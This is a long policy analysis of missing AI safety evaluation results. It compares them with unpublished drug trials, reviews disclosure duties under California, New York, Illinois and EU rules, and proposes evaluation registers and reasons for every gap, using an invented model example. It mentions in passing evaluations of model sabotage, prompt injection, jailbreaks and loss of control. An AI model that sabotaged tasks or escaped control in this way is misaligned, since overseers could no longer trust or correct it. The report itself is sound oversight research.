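Reviewers who combine medical studies have to decide how much missing results matter. In 2023 Matthew Page and colleagues published a tool for this, ROB-ME ("risk of bias due to missing evidence"). The reviewer draws up a table with studies in the rows and outcomes in the columns, much like a coverage table, then uses mainly registry entries and protocols to work out whether the researchers measured the outcome for each empty cell.

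The reviewer then considers whether the result is likely to be missing because of what it showed, and whether including it would noticeably change the combined estimate. The reviewer also considers how likely it is that the search missed whole studies. The final rating for the meta-analysis is low risk, some concerns or high risk.

These questions would work for a table of AI safety results. OpenAI's dropped prompt-injection tests would raise little concern because the company explained why it dropped them. The absence of AISI's pre-release results for Mythos 5.1 is harder to rate, because Anthropic had no AISI score to hide but knew the model well enough to guess how it would score. OpenAI's cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra resembles an unpublished study, except that the public knows it existed.

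For many other cells, the reviewer couldn't complete the first step, which is to find out whether anyone ran the test. A medical reviewer can often do this in a few minutes by checking the registry, and an evaluation register (a dated public list of planned evaluations) would make the same check possible for AI.

### What carries over to AI

AI developers, like drug companies, pay for many of the tests of their own products and profit from good results. The antidepressant studies show how much this incentive can bias a published record even if most of the individual numbers are accurate. Epoch AI found no gross exaggeration in the science scores it checked, but checking reported scores would have missed the 22 unpublished negative antidepressant trials.

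Developers also have many outcomes to choose from. The median Danish trial had 27, while Anthropic gave METR scores on 212 benchmarks for Mythos 5.1 alone. If a developer compared two equally good models on 212 unrelated measures, it would expect about five statistically significant improvements by chance. It could report only those five in a launch announcement, and every number would be correct.

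The medical evidence that harms go unreported probably carries over too, but it is less clear that sponsors leave out the most alarming ones in particular. In the Danish trials, the odds of full reporting were 4.7 times as high for statistically significant harm results as for non-significant ones. But a significant result could mean that the treatment caused either more or less harm than the alternative, so the ratio doesn't show which kind researchers preferred to publish. It is also based on only 18 trials and could be anywhere from 1.8 to 12. Harms were certainly reported poorly, but carelessness and lack of interest may explain this as much as concealment does.

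A registry also can't reveal a harm that nobody planned to look for. Gaikwad draws a parallel with medicine, where the FDA kept women who could become pregnant out of most early drug trials from 1977 to 1993. Researchers could have reported every planned outcome of those trials and still learned little about how the drugs affected women. Gaikwad recommends that the makers of a safety benchmark state which languages, countries and uses it covers. A registry entry can help because it lists who can take part in a trial, but someone still has to notice which groups are left out.

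### Where AI is different

**AI models are replaced much faster than drugs.** Within three months of GPT-6 Astra's release, AISI had published test results for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Under a one-year reporting deadline like the one for drug trials, results would often arrive after customers had moved to another model.

This is a good argument against copying the deadline, but not against recording plans. A developer could write one plan for a family of models and say which version each result belongs to. Ulurmak and Kurban want evaluators to fix the number of attack attempts in advance and tie results to a specific model version. An automated test with a fixed set of questions needs a much shorter plan than a drug trial, because the evaluator doesn't have to recruit patients or follow them for months.

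Many AI tests are quick and improvised. A researcher may try dozens of prompts in an afternoon before finding a worrying behaviour that a fixed plan would have missed. If researchers had to register every attempt, they would probably explore less. Medicine handles this problem by labelling unplanned outcomes, which the COMPare team accepted as long as the article said they were unplanned. A system card could likewise separate planned tests from later discoveries.

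A harder problem is that AI tests are cheap to run, so a developer could run one privately, see that its model does well, and only then register the test as a plan. A drug company can't easily do this, because a large trial takes years and needs hundreds of patients. It would be more difficult for AI developers if they had to register before the final version of the model existed, or if an outside body supplied new questions. Without a rule like these, a dated plan is weaker evidence for an AI test than for a drug trial.

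**Some AI results are dangerous to publish.** A bioweapons exercise can produce details that could help an attacker, which few drug trials do. But medical registries already allow some confidentiality. Sponsors can apply to delay their results, for instance while a drug awaits approval, and DeVito and colleagues found 666 trials with such a delay. The public can see that those trials exist and that the results are due later. A developer could similarly disclose that it had run a bioweapons test, and publish the score without the tasks.

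Confidentiality does make it harder for outsiders to check who is complying. ClinicalTrials.gov doesn't reveal whether a trial belongs to a pending drug application, because that is a commercial secret. DeVito and colleagues had to leave a trial out of their count when they needed that information to tell whether the law applied. Exemptions for hazardous AI results would create the same problem, especially if developers could decide for themselves what was hazardous.

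**No public body is known to hold a complete set of test results for AI models.** Turner and colleagues could measure the bias in the antidepressant literature only because the FDA had the trial results that were missing from the journals. AISI has the results of its own tests, but other evaluators and the developers hold the rest.

Public plans would replace part of that file. The COMPare team needed only protocols, registry entries and articles to show that planned outcomes were missing, and a similar group could compare a developer's plan with its system card within days of a launch. The job might be easier, because a developer publishes its own system card and can't blame an editor for cutting results to save space. But a plan doesn't contain the missing scores. If a developer planned ten tests and reported six, outsiders would still have to estimate the other four scores or find somebody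 willing to run those tests again.

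## What do laws and voluntary codes already require developers to report?

Developers have published most of their safety results voluntarily, but some reporting is now compulsory. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the largest AI models, and the European Union has a code of practice that developers can follow to meet their duties under its AI Act. Neither the state laws nor the code requires a developer to tell the public which tests it skipped, which bad results it left out of a summary or which outside evaluators it turned away.

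| | Developers covered | Who receives test results | Status in December 2026 | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Those training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations; fuller duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | The public, in summary | In force since January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same | The public, in summary | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
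| Illinois, SB 315 | The same | The public, in summary; an auditor in more detail | Takes effect on 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 | The same as New York |
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories whose models pose "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations | The EU's AI Office, in detail | Voluntary, but the AI Act's duties are binding | €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, under the AI Act |

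The thresholds are based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Many of the 857 Chinese releases that SemiAnalysis counted are probably too small to reach either threshold, so these rules would do little to fill that gap.

### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a developer to publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model or a substantially changed version of an old one. For smaller companies, the report covers only basic facts such as the release date, the supported languages and the intended uses. A company with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far third-party evaluators were involved. It can put all this in a system card.

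The law counts a risk as catastrophic only if a model could contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The model would have to do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or by escaping its developer's or user's control. A developer can therefore comply without reporting anything on bias, privacy or most of the other subjects that Reuel and colleagues scored.

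Developers must report on a model once a third party can use it, even if they offer it only to selected partners, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1. Lending a model to an evaluator or keeping it inside the company doesn't trigger this duty, so OpenAI didn't have to publish a report on GPT-6.1 Astra after shelving it.

Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. The public can't obtain these summaries through a records request. According to an analysis from the California Legislature, late amendments removed internal-use assessments from the public disclosure rules and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. An earlier draft before the State Assembly would have required annual outside audits from 2030, but the final law doesn't.

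Developers may redact their reports to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they safely can, so readers at least learn that something is missing. They must also keep the unredacted version for five years.

But the law requires only summaries, and a developer can leave a number out of a summary without redacting anything. Suppose a company runs ten biology tests and writes that "the model remained below our threshold for serious concern". That sentence may accurately summarize all ten results, but it would leave all ten cells in a coverage table empty.

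The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A company that described six reassuring results and hid four alarming ones might break this rule, though it would have a defence if it acted in good faith and its statement was reasonable under the circumstances. A court would have to decide how much a summary can omit before it misleads.

SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company sets danger thresholds, uses third parties and decides whether to release a model, but the company chooses the tests. A company that promises a particular virology test and skips it breaks the law, but if it promises only "appropriate evaluations", a missing test is hard to prove. This gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks.

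A framework is also a weaker commitment than a registered trial plan, because a company can change it after seeing a model's results, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

### New York and Illinois

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies most of California's reporting duties and redaction rules. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley.

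New York adds an office within its Department of Financial Services that can consider further reporting or publication requirements. The office could ask for a list of planned or skipped tests without waiting for a new law, but it doesn't have to. It will also publish a list of the large developers registered with it. Outsiders could use that list to check which companies should be publishing reports, but not to work out which models or tests to look for.

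The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, signed in July 2026, requires large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to do so. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer, and the fee can't depend on the findings. The developer must provide all the material the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of its published documents.

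If a developer ran eight tests and its system card covered only five, an auditor might be the first outsider to find out. The auditor must describe any material departure from the law's requirements, and the developer must publish the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The developer can redact the report before publishing it, and the state's attorney general also gets the redacted version. The auditor checks whether the developer followed the rules and doesn't have to repeat any tests. An annual audit may come too late for customers, because developers replace their models quickly.

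Illinois also requires developers to publish their summaries in a machine-readable format, which should make it easier to build coverage tables. Lawyers have interpreted the start date for transparency reports differently. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the governor signed the bill, puts the first reports in 2028. The bill's text applies that date only to the framework and the audit, which suggests that reports are due from January 2027. The difference should matter little for companies that already publish reports under California's law.

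Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that only the Illinois attorney general can enforce the law. The same is true of the reporting duties in California and New York, so customers and rivals can't sue over a missing result under any of these laws. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that only just counts as large, at $500 million, and a much smaller share for the biggest developers.

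### The EU Code of Practice

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) asks developers for much more detail than the American laws do, but most of it goes to the regulator. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code in 2025, while Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign must still meet the AI Act's requirements, but it can use other means to show that it complies.

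The Code's safety chapter covers models with *systemic risk*, meaning that their capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models and could cause large-scale harm. In a statement included in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting said they had assumed the rules would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, and warned that hundreds of models might pass the 10²⁵ threshold within a few years.

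By the time a signatory puts such a model on the EU market, it must send the AI Office a Model Report. The report has to include:

- all evaluation results relevant to understanding the model's systemic risks, with the methods, scoring and elicitation behind them;
- a comparison of the risks with safeguards in place and with the model's abilities fully brought out, much like the paired results that Bowen and colleagues wanted companies to publish;
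- at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation;
- a description of the access and resources that internal and external testers had.

The random examples make it harder for developers to show the regulator only a model's best behaviour. But five is a small sample. If a model misbehaves in 10% of runs, there is only a 41% chance that at least one of the five will show it (1 − 0.9⁵), though the AI Office can ask for more examples.

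Signatories can't redact the report they send to the AI Office unless national security law requires it. They may deliver it up to 15 business days late if the office thinks they are acting in good faith and they send an interim version first. They must normally update the report for their most capable models every six months and include a log of the changes, but they can skip an update if, for example, the model hasn't changed.

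These reports could give the AI Office a file similar to the one the FDA holds on drug trials. The file would still be incomplete, because signatories decide which results are "relevant" and the duty covers only models on the EU market. Outsiders would also need access to the file to compare it with published results, as Turner and colleagues did for antidepressants. The Code requires companies to publish a summary only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can remove sensitive commercial information from it.

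According to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the rules took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not use its enforcement powers until a year later. The possible fines are much larger than in the American states. A company with $10 billion in revenue could be fined up to $300 million, which is 300 times California's maximum for a single violation.

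### Must a developer disclose its gaps?

| | Tests it did not run | Results it withheld | Outside evaluators it turned away |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | No | Only that it made redactions, and why | No |
| RAISE Act | No | Only that it made redactions, and why | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | No, but from 2028 an auditor must report material breaches | As in California, but an auditor can see the redacted material | No |
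| EU Code of Practice | No, but it must justify having no external evaluator | It must give the AI Office all relevant results | No |

The EU Code comes closest to requiring an explanation for missing outside tests. According to Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), signatories must have qualified independent evaluators assess a model unless the model is comparably safe to one already shown to be safe, or the signatory can't find an evaluator after reasonable efforts. Signatories must also give evaluators adequate access, which can include the version with the fewest safeguards. A signatory that uses no outside evaluator has to tell the AI Office which exception applies.

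A company that uses one evaluator has to explain that choice but doesn't have to name the evaluators it refused. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic could describe METR's work in its system card without mentioning that AISI had no access. That would satisfy the American rules on third-party involvement, even though readers most needed to know about the missing AISI results.

Government requests can also go unreported. The Code requires signatories to tell the AI Office whether outside bodies, including governments, influenced the decision to release a model. This might not cover a request to delay AISI's testing, because such a request concerns who tests the model rather than whether the company releases it. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government.

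### Publishing tests and carrying them out

A law can require developers to publish the results of whatever tests they run, or it can require them to run particular tests. Suppose a regulator lists ten tests. Developer D runs six and publishes all six results, while Developer E runs all ten and publishes only the six best. In both cases, readers see that four results are missing.

| | Duty to publish every result | Duty to run the ten tests |
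|---|---|---|
| D: runs six, publishes six | Complies | Breaks the rule |
| E: runs ten, publishes six | Breaks the rule | Complies |

A duty to publish results by a deadline addresses withheld and late results, but not tests that nobody ran. It may even discourage companies from testing. This risk is greater for AI than for drugs, because a drug company usually needs trial results to get a product approved.

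Requiring companies to run specific tests makes those tests harder to skip, but companies can still keep the results private unless they also have to publish them. They can also run a required test with so little effort to elicit the model's capabilities that a dangerous model gets a low score. A fixed list of tests also goes out of date. If every new model passed the tests named in a law, the reported results would be complete but provide little useful information.

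Even together, the two duties wouldn't cover harms missing from the list or, usually, models that a company never releases. They also wouldn't give outside evaluators access to models unless the law required someone other than the developer to run the tests.

The American laws mostly require companies to publish information, though they also require them to run any tests promised in their own frameworks. The EU Code contains more testing requirements. Signatories must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. But they choose their own tests, so two companies can both comply without producing comparable results.

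### The Seoul commitments and the G7 reports

Before these rules existed, 16 companies made voluntary commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They agreed to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025, and to be open about how they carried them out. They could keep information private if publishing it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit. The commitments didn't name any tests or set a deadline for reporting a model's results.

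The record is mixed. Four more companies joined later, and in 2025 METR counted 12 companies with a published framework. xAI published only a draft by the February deadline, missed its own May target for finishing it, and released a full version in August.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, launched a separate reporting scheme for the G7 countries' Hiroshima process in February 2025. Companies answer a questionnaire about how they identify and manage risks, and about 20 organisations had their answers published that spring. The answers describe general practices, so they can help readers understand a company's approach but rarely fill a cell in a coverage table.

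### Disputes over missing and late reports

Several disputes in 2025 concerned late or missing system cards. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March as an experimental model and published its model card about three weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was keeping them and that outside testers, including AISI, had checked the model. A delay like this would be harder to justify under SB 53, which has no exemption for experimental releases.

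xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card. When critics suggested that the company hadn't tested the model for dangerous capabilities, its safety adviser Dan Hendrycks said that it had. A card followed in August. For those six weeks, outsiders had only his word that the results existed, and no way of knowing what they were.

OpenAI didn't publish a system card with GPT-4.1 in April 2025, saying that it wasn't a frontier model. SB 53 replaces that kind of judgement with a threshold for computing power. But developers often keep their training figures secret, so outsiders may be unable to tell whether a model without a report should have had one. The law requires California's Department of Technology to consider whether outsiders can verify which developers are covered when it recommends changes to the definitions. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027.

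In February 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model's cybersecurity capability as high. The watchdog argued that OpenAI's own framework therefore required safeguards against misaligned behaviour, and that the company hadn't put them in place. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It said the framework required those safeguards only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that indirect tests and expert judgement suggested this one couldn't.

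The dispute over safeguards depended partly on a missing result. A direct test of how long GPT-5.3-Codex could work independently might have settled whether OpenAI's reading of its framework allowed the model's release, but SB 53 didn't require the company to run one.

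## What should developers and evaluators disclose?

The American laws and the EU Code let developers decide how much the public learns about each test. Since 2025, researchers have proposed several reporting standards that would give readers more information. Most cover tests that somebody has run and decided to publish, so they need additions to cover missing results.

### Reporting a test in full

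McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks in a system card. Among other things, a developer should give:

- the exact model version, and the safeguards that were active during the test;
- the number of questions and the number of runs;
- a sample question and answer, with dangerous parts blacked out if necessary;
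- the scores that would count as evidence for or against a dangerous ability, and whether it chose them before running the test;
- how long its staff had to interpret the results before release.

Setting score thresholds before testing matters because a developer could otherwise move them after seeing the results. For example, a developer might register in advance that a score below 60% would be strong evidence that its model lacks expert skill at fixing laboratory problems. If the model then scores 65%, the developer can't raise the threshold to 70% to make the result count as such evidence.

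McCaslin and colleagues warn against using STREAM to judge whether a model is safe, because a system card can meet all the criteria and still describe a dangerous model or a badly designed test. The standard also applies to each reported test separately, so a developer that ran ten biology tests and reported only three could get full marks for all three if it described them perfectly.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) checks the spring 2025 system cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against the standard. Some of the 28 criteria are alternatives, which left 23 to check. Eight of these were fully met by at least one card, and another eight were partly met by at least one. No card met the other seven, which included giving a sample question and describing elicitation in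 full. None of the cards specified a result that would have proved the company's conclusions wrong.

The format of a test can affect whether it shows a difference between models. OpenAI gave o3 an early version of the Virology Capabilities Test in which the model picks a single answer. Both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%, so o3 seemed to be no better at virology. SecureBio later gave both models a harder version in which they had to find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. OpenAI had stated which format it used, and SecureBio hadn't yet published its recommended method, so this wasn't concealment. But a reader who saw only the system card would have missed a gain in a dangerous ability.

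All three researchers had helped write STREAM, and they found that applying it took some judgement. Two of them scored most tests separately before discussing their differences, and they also gave the companies a chance to object. They deliberately chose some of the most detailed cards of the time, so other developers' cards probably left out more.

### Describing the evaluator and the conditions

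Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, proposed a similar checklist for the circumstances of a test. An audit card describes:

- who the evaluators are, and how the developer chose and paid them;
- what they tested, and how;
- what access, time and computing power they had;
- who reviewed their work.

It also explains the reasons for their choices, their assumptions and the limits of their findings.

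Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports by developers and outside evaluators from 0 to 2 on each of these items. The reports averaged 1.25 for describing what the evaluators had tested, but 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for how the developer had chosen and paid the evaluators. Only seven reports gave any information on access and resources, and none gave a full account. No report specified which changes to the model would make its findings out of date.

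A report can get full marks on the item about review either by describing a thorough review or by saying that nobody reviewed it and explaining why. This seems right for a disclosure standard, because an evaluator with a weak process has nothing to gain by hiding it.

Both standards require someone to fill in a form, and *Evaluation Cards* notes that developers haven't widely adopted this kind of documentation. It proposes a format that uses software to collect information that is already public. The format traces each score from a family of related tests down to the scoring rule. For example, it shows that GPT-5's score of 0.994 on "MATH" is its accuracy on the advanced part of the MATH-500 set.

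The software also flags missing test settings, gaps in documentation, scores from only one source, and differences between reported scores. For the typical benchmark, it found only 10.7% of the documentation specified in the format. When several organisations reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. The EvalEval Coalition, which runs the tool, lets anyone report a wrong or missing number and keeps a record of corrections.

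Automation makes the format much easier to use, but software can't collect unpublished results. The format leaves the recording of plans made before a test to separate registration systems. It includes an optional field for marking a model or benchmark as superseded.

### Publishing evidence or conclusions

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that publication alone isn't enough, because much of the important information is confidential and takes expertise to interpret. They also point out that public documents rarely reveal whether a company softened or withheld bad findings. They want independent auditors to inspect non-public material and publish conclusions that outsiders can rely on.

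Their proposal has four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice, and they recommend it for frontier developers in general. The second gives auditors more access and relies less on the company's word, and they recommend that the leading companies adopt it soon. The third and fourth levels aren't yet feasible. At the fourth, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company.

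Auditors would have to disclose their financial ties to the company. Standard terms would stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. An audit's conclusions would expire once its main assumptions no longer held. The public might get a redacted report, while the company's board and sometimes a regulator would get the full one.

Cotra (2026), who works at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies and outside investigators should publish as much of the evidence as they can on the risk of humanity losing control of AI. She thinks it is too early to concentrate on verification, because companies' claims about this risk are too vague to verify and nobody has a settled way to measure it. If the evidence were public, competitors could copy safety methods that work, and outside scientists could form their own views. It would also be easier to tell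 which evaluators are competent and which are too friendly to the companies.

An evaluator who publishes only a verdict can leave out awkward evidence as easily as a developer can. Cotra accepts, however, that full disclosure isn't possible. METR published an appendix on its methods with its August 2026 investigation of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, but withheld its prompts and code.

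Audits and published evidence suit different problems. An auditor can check whether a developer ran the tests it listed and whether the scores are right. Audits don't help much when nobody has a good test for a risk. In that case, scientists need to see the raw evidence and argue about it.

Economic theory gives another reason to ask for more than a pass/fail result. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019), in *Test Design*, found that when sellers choose what information to provide, simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate the market. "Below our threshold for serious concern" is a pass/fail result, and a developer can report it without revealing how far below the threshold the model was.

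### A register and a reason for every gap

These proposals cover most of what readers need to interpret a published result. To account for missing results, readers also need to know what the developer planned to test and why each result is absent. Some of the disclosures below come from published proposals, and others are inferences from the evidence on missing results.

| Who discloses | What | Basis |
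|---|---|---|
| Developers | A dated evaluation register | Inferred from drug trial registries |
| Developers | A coverage table with a reason for every gap | Inferred from the unexplained gaps in system cards |
| Developers | The exact model version | McCaslin and colleagues |
| Developers | Results with and without safeguards | Bowen and colleagues |
| Developers | The date of any late result | Inferred from OpenAI's late additions for GPT-6 Astra |
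| Evaluators | Access, time and funding | Staufer and colleagues; Brundage and colleagues |
| Evaluators | Refused requests, and redactions | Inferred from the dispute over Mythos 5.1 and from METR's work on it |
| Publishers of rankings | Coverage, shared-test comparisons and a sensitivity analysis | Inferred from the statistics of missing data |

An entry in the register could be as short as "Virology Capabilities Test, multiple-answer version, three runs, safeguards off, threshold 40%". It would stop a developer from quietly switching to an easier format, or from running the test ten times and publishing only the lowest score. Developers should publish the register before they finish training the final model, and date any later changes.

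A developer could avoid gaps in its coverage table by registering very few tests, so the table should also include tests that its main competitors publish. The table will still miss harms that nobody tests for, and Yu and colleagues found that only 72 of the 210 safety benchmarks in their review specified which risks they left out.

Five reasons would cover most gaps. Each is more useful with a detail that readers can check.

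| Reason | Detail to add | What a reader can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Not run | Why the developer skipped the test | Ask somebody else to run it |
| Too costly | An estimate of the cost | Judge whether the developer could afford it, or offer to pay |
| Withheld as hazardous | Who else holds the result | Ask that body what it can confirm |
| Access refused | Who asked, who refused and when | Check with the evaluator |
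| Superseded | The new test, and the last score on the old one | Judge whether the old test had become too easy |

A developer that wants to withhold a score only because it is embarrassing can't truthfully give any of these reasons. It would have to publish the score or give a false reason. A false reason is riskier than silence, because an auditor or a former employee could expose it, and California's law prohibits some false statements about catastrophic risk.

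The work should be modest for a developer, which already knows which tests it ran. When McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers for STREAM, they found that a few sentences were enough for many of the criteria.

### Results that are dangerous to publish

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, suggests how to divide up sensitive information on biological risk in its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*. Public benchmark results, the main findings and the limits of a study go in a public tier. More detailed methods and analysis go to trusted networks, and specific weaknesses of a model stay private. Most of what belongs in a coverage table would therefore be public.

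However, the forum adds that the tier for many items, including the main findings, may depend on the results. This is understandable, because a successful attempt to plan a bioweapon might help an attacker, while a failed one is of little use. But under this rule, results would be missing not at random (MNAR), and the published scores would make AI look less dangerous than it is.

If a developer states in the register, before testing, which details it will withhold, their absence is not evidence about the score. For example, it could commit to keeping the details of a bioweapons exercise private whatever the outcome.

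An evaluator that withholds sensitive details can often still publish the score. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* argues for as much transparency as possible. According to AISI's summary, the exceptions are details such as weapons-related datasets and jailbreaking methods. An attacker could use those details but would learn little from a percentage score.

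If even the score is too sensitive to publish, the developer can share it confidentially. McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving sensitive details to an independent body, such as an AI safety institute, which then writes a statement for the system card. The statement would be most useful if it covered whether the developer had handed over every result it promised and whether the score had crossed the registered threshold. The EU's AI Office and the auditors required in Illinois from 2028 could do this, since developers will have to show them unredacted material.

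### A disclosure for an invented model

Suppose a developer publishes its register on 1 June, finishes training a model called Heron 3 on 30 June and releases it on 3 August. Its disclosure might look like this.

| Test of version heron-3-0630 | Safeguards on | Safeguards off | Notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology questions answered correctly | 4% | 41% | Three runs |
| Software exploits completed | 3% | 27% | Three runs |
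| Sabotage during coding tasks | 1% | 1% | One run of 2,000 tasks |
| Successful prompt injections, new set | 6% | 31% | Late result, added on 19 August |
| Successful prompt injections, old set | missing | missing | Superseded by the new set; the last model scored 0.2% |
| Bioweapons planning exercise | missing | missing | Withheld as hazardous, as planned on 1 June; the auditor has the score and confirms it is below the registered threshold |
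| Novice laboratory trial | missing | missing | Too costly: about $2 million |
| Network attack, run by a government institute | missing | missing | Access refused: the institute asked on 20 May and the developer declined on 20 July |
| Jailbreaks in Hindi and Swahili | missing | missing | Not run: the developer had no speakers to check the translations |

A system card with only the second column would show four low numbers and no sign of the five gaps. The third column shows that Heron 3 has considerable knowledge of virology and that its safeguards block about nine-tenths of it.

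The five gaps also call for different responses. The old prompt-injection test had become too easy, so its absence hardly matters. A charity could pay for the laboratory trial, and a university with Hindi and Swahili speakers could run the jailbreak test for very little. The refusal is the most worrying gap, because the developer gave no reason for it and probably knew roughly how well the model could hack. The late result matters to customers who chose Heron 3 in its first 16 days, when they couldn't have known about its weakness to prompt injections.

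### What evaluators could disclose

Audit cards can record the conditions under which an evaluator worked, but they don't cover evaluators that never got access. Evaluators could therefore keep a public log of their access requests, with the date of each request, the answer and the access they received. The institute that wanted to test Heron 3 would list the refusal in its log, and the developer would list it too. If only one of them did, readers would know that the other's record was incomplete.

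An evaluator may not want to annoy a developer whose next model it hopes to test. The log would be less provocative if evaluators published it on fixed dates and included every developer, so that no entry looked like a special complaint. A shared rule would also help. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of AI institutes, published its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* for third-party evaluators. The network would be a natural place to agree on a common format, because its members include Britain and the United States, which were on opposite sides of that autumn's dispute over access.

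Reports should also give the number of days the evaluator had, the safeguards that were switched off, and any right the developer had to delay or edit the report. For each redaction, readers need to know who asked for it and what kind of material it removed. Some evaluators already have written rules on independence. SecureBio, for example, follows a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum and adds its own principles. It has also published reports on its pre-release tests separately from the developers.

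Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that fuller reporting takes time that small organisations may not have. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that frontier companies pay into a common fund for independent assessments. An evaluator would then depend less on the company whose model it was testing, but the money would still come from frontier companies, so evaluators should disclose it as they would any other funding.

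### How compulsory publication can discourage testing

Requiring developers to publish every result they have can lead them to run fewer tests. *The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1984; journal version 1985) analyses this problem for a seller that can test its product at no cost.

Suppose a developer doesn't know how often its model fails a jailbreak test. The rate is equally likely to be 10% or 30%, so the expected rate is 20%. Customers would pay a total of $12 million if they expected a rate of 10%, $10 million at 20% and nothing at 30%.

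If publication is voluntary, the developer ends up testing:

1. Suppose customers assume at first that a silent developer hasn't run the test. They expect a rate of 20% and pay $10 million.
2. The developer can then gain by testing in secret. It publishes a 10% and earns $12 million, or hides a 30% and still earns $10 million. That averages $11 million.
3. Customers know that the test is free, so they work out that a silent developer must be hiding a 30%, and they pay nothing.
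4. Silence is now worthless, so the developer runs the test and publishes a good result. Customers learn the true rate either way, and the developer earns $6 million on average.

If the law says that a developer must publish any result it has, the reasoning changes:

1. A silent developer can't be hiding anything, so customers believe it hasn't run the test and pay $10 million.
2. A developer that tests earns $12 million or nothing, an average of $6 million.
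3. The developer therefore doesn't test, and nobody learns the rate.

Under the stricter rule, the public knows less and the developer earns $4 million more. This happens only if the developer would lose more from a bad result than it would gain from a good one. If customers would still pay $9 million for a model with a 30% failure rate, testing would bring in $10.5 million on average, and the developer would test under either rule.

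Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, studied tests that cost money. As in Dye's model, customers then can't be sure that a silent firm is hiding something. A voluntary rule lets firms publish good results and withhold bad ones, so more firms test than under a mandatory rule, but the public never sees the bad results. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society, depending on the circumstances.

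They also describe two ways around the problem. A government that could perfectly control which tests firms run would lose nothing by making them publish the results. In practice, regulators don't know enough to control testing that well. For instance, American rules require bicycle makers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one. A compulsory jailbreak test could easily be just as narrow.

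The other way is *strict liability*, which makes a firm pay for any harm its product causes, however careful it was. In their model, customers always get compensation, so they don't need to know the risk, and it makes no difference whether the law requires disclosure. Strict liability would work less well for AI if nobody could trace a harm to a particular model, or if the damage was more than the company could pay.

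The coverage table could also give developers a reason to test. If customers refused to buy a model marked "not run" on a cheap and important test, the developer in the example would choose to test, because it would make an average of $6 million by testing and nothing otherwise. Without that pressure, developers could mark tests "not run" with little consequence. A rule that requires developers to publish everything should therefore come with a short list of tests that they must run. Outside testing also encourages developers to test, because they gain little by staying ignorant if somebody else is going to find out.

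The danger is probably greatest for tests whose main use is to reveal an alarming ability. Developers would keep collecting many other results under any rule, because they need them to improve their models. But Polinsky and Shavell assume that the state can at least sometimes find out whether a firm has a result. If a regulator could never find out, a developer might run a test in private and report it as "not run".

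### What rankings should show

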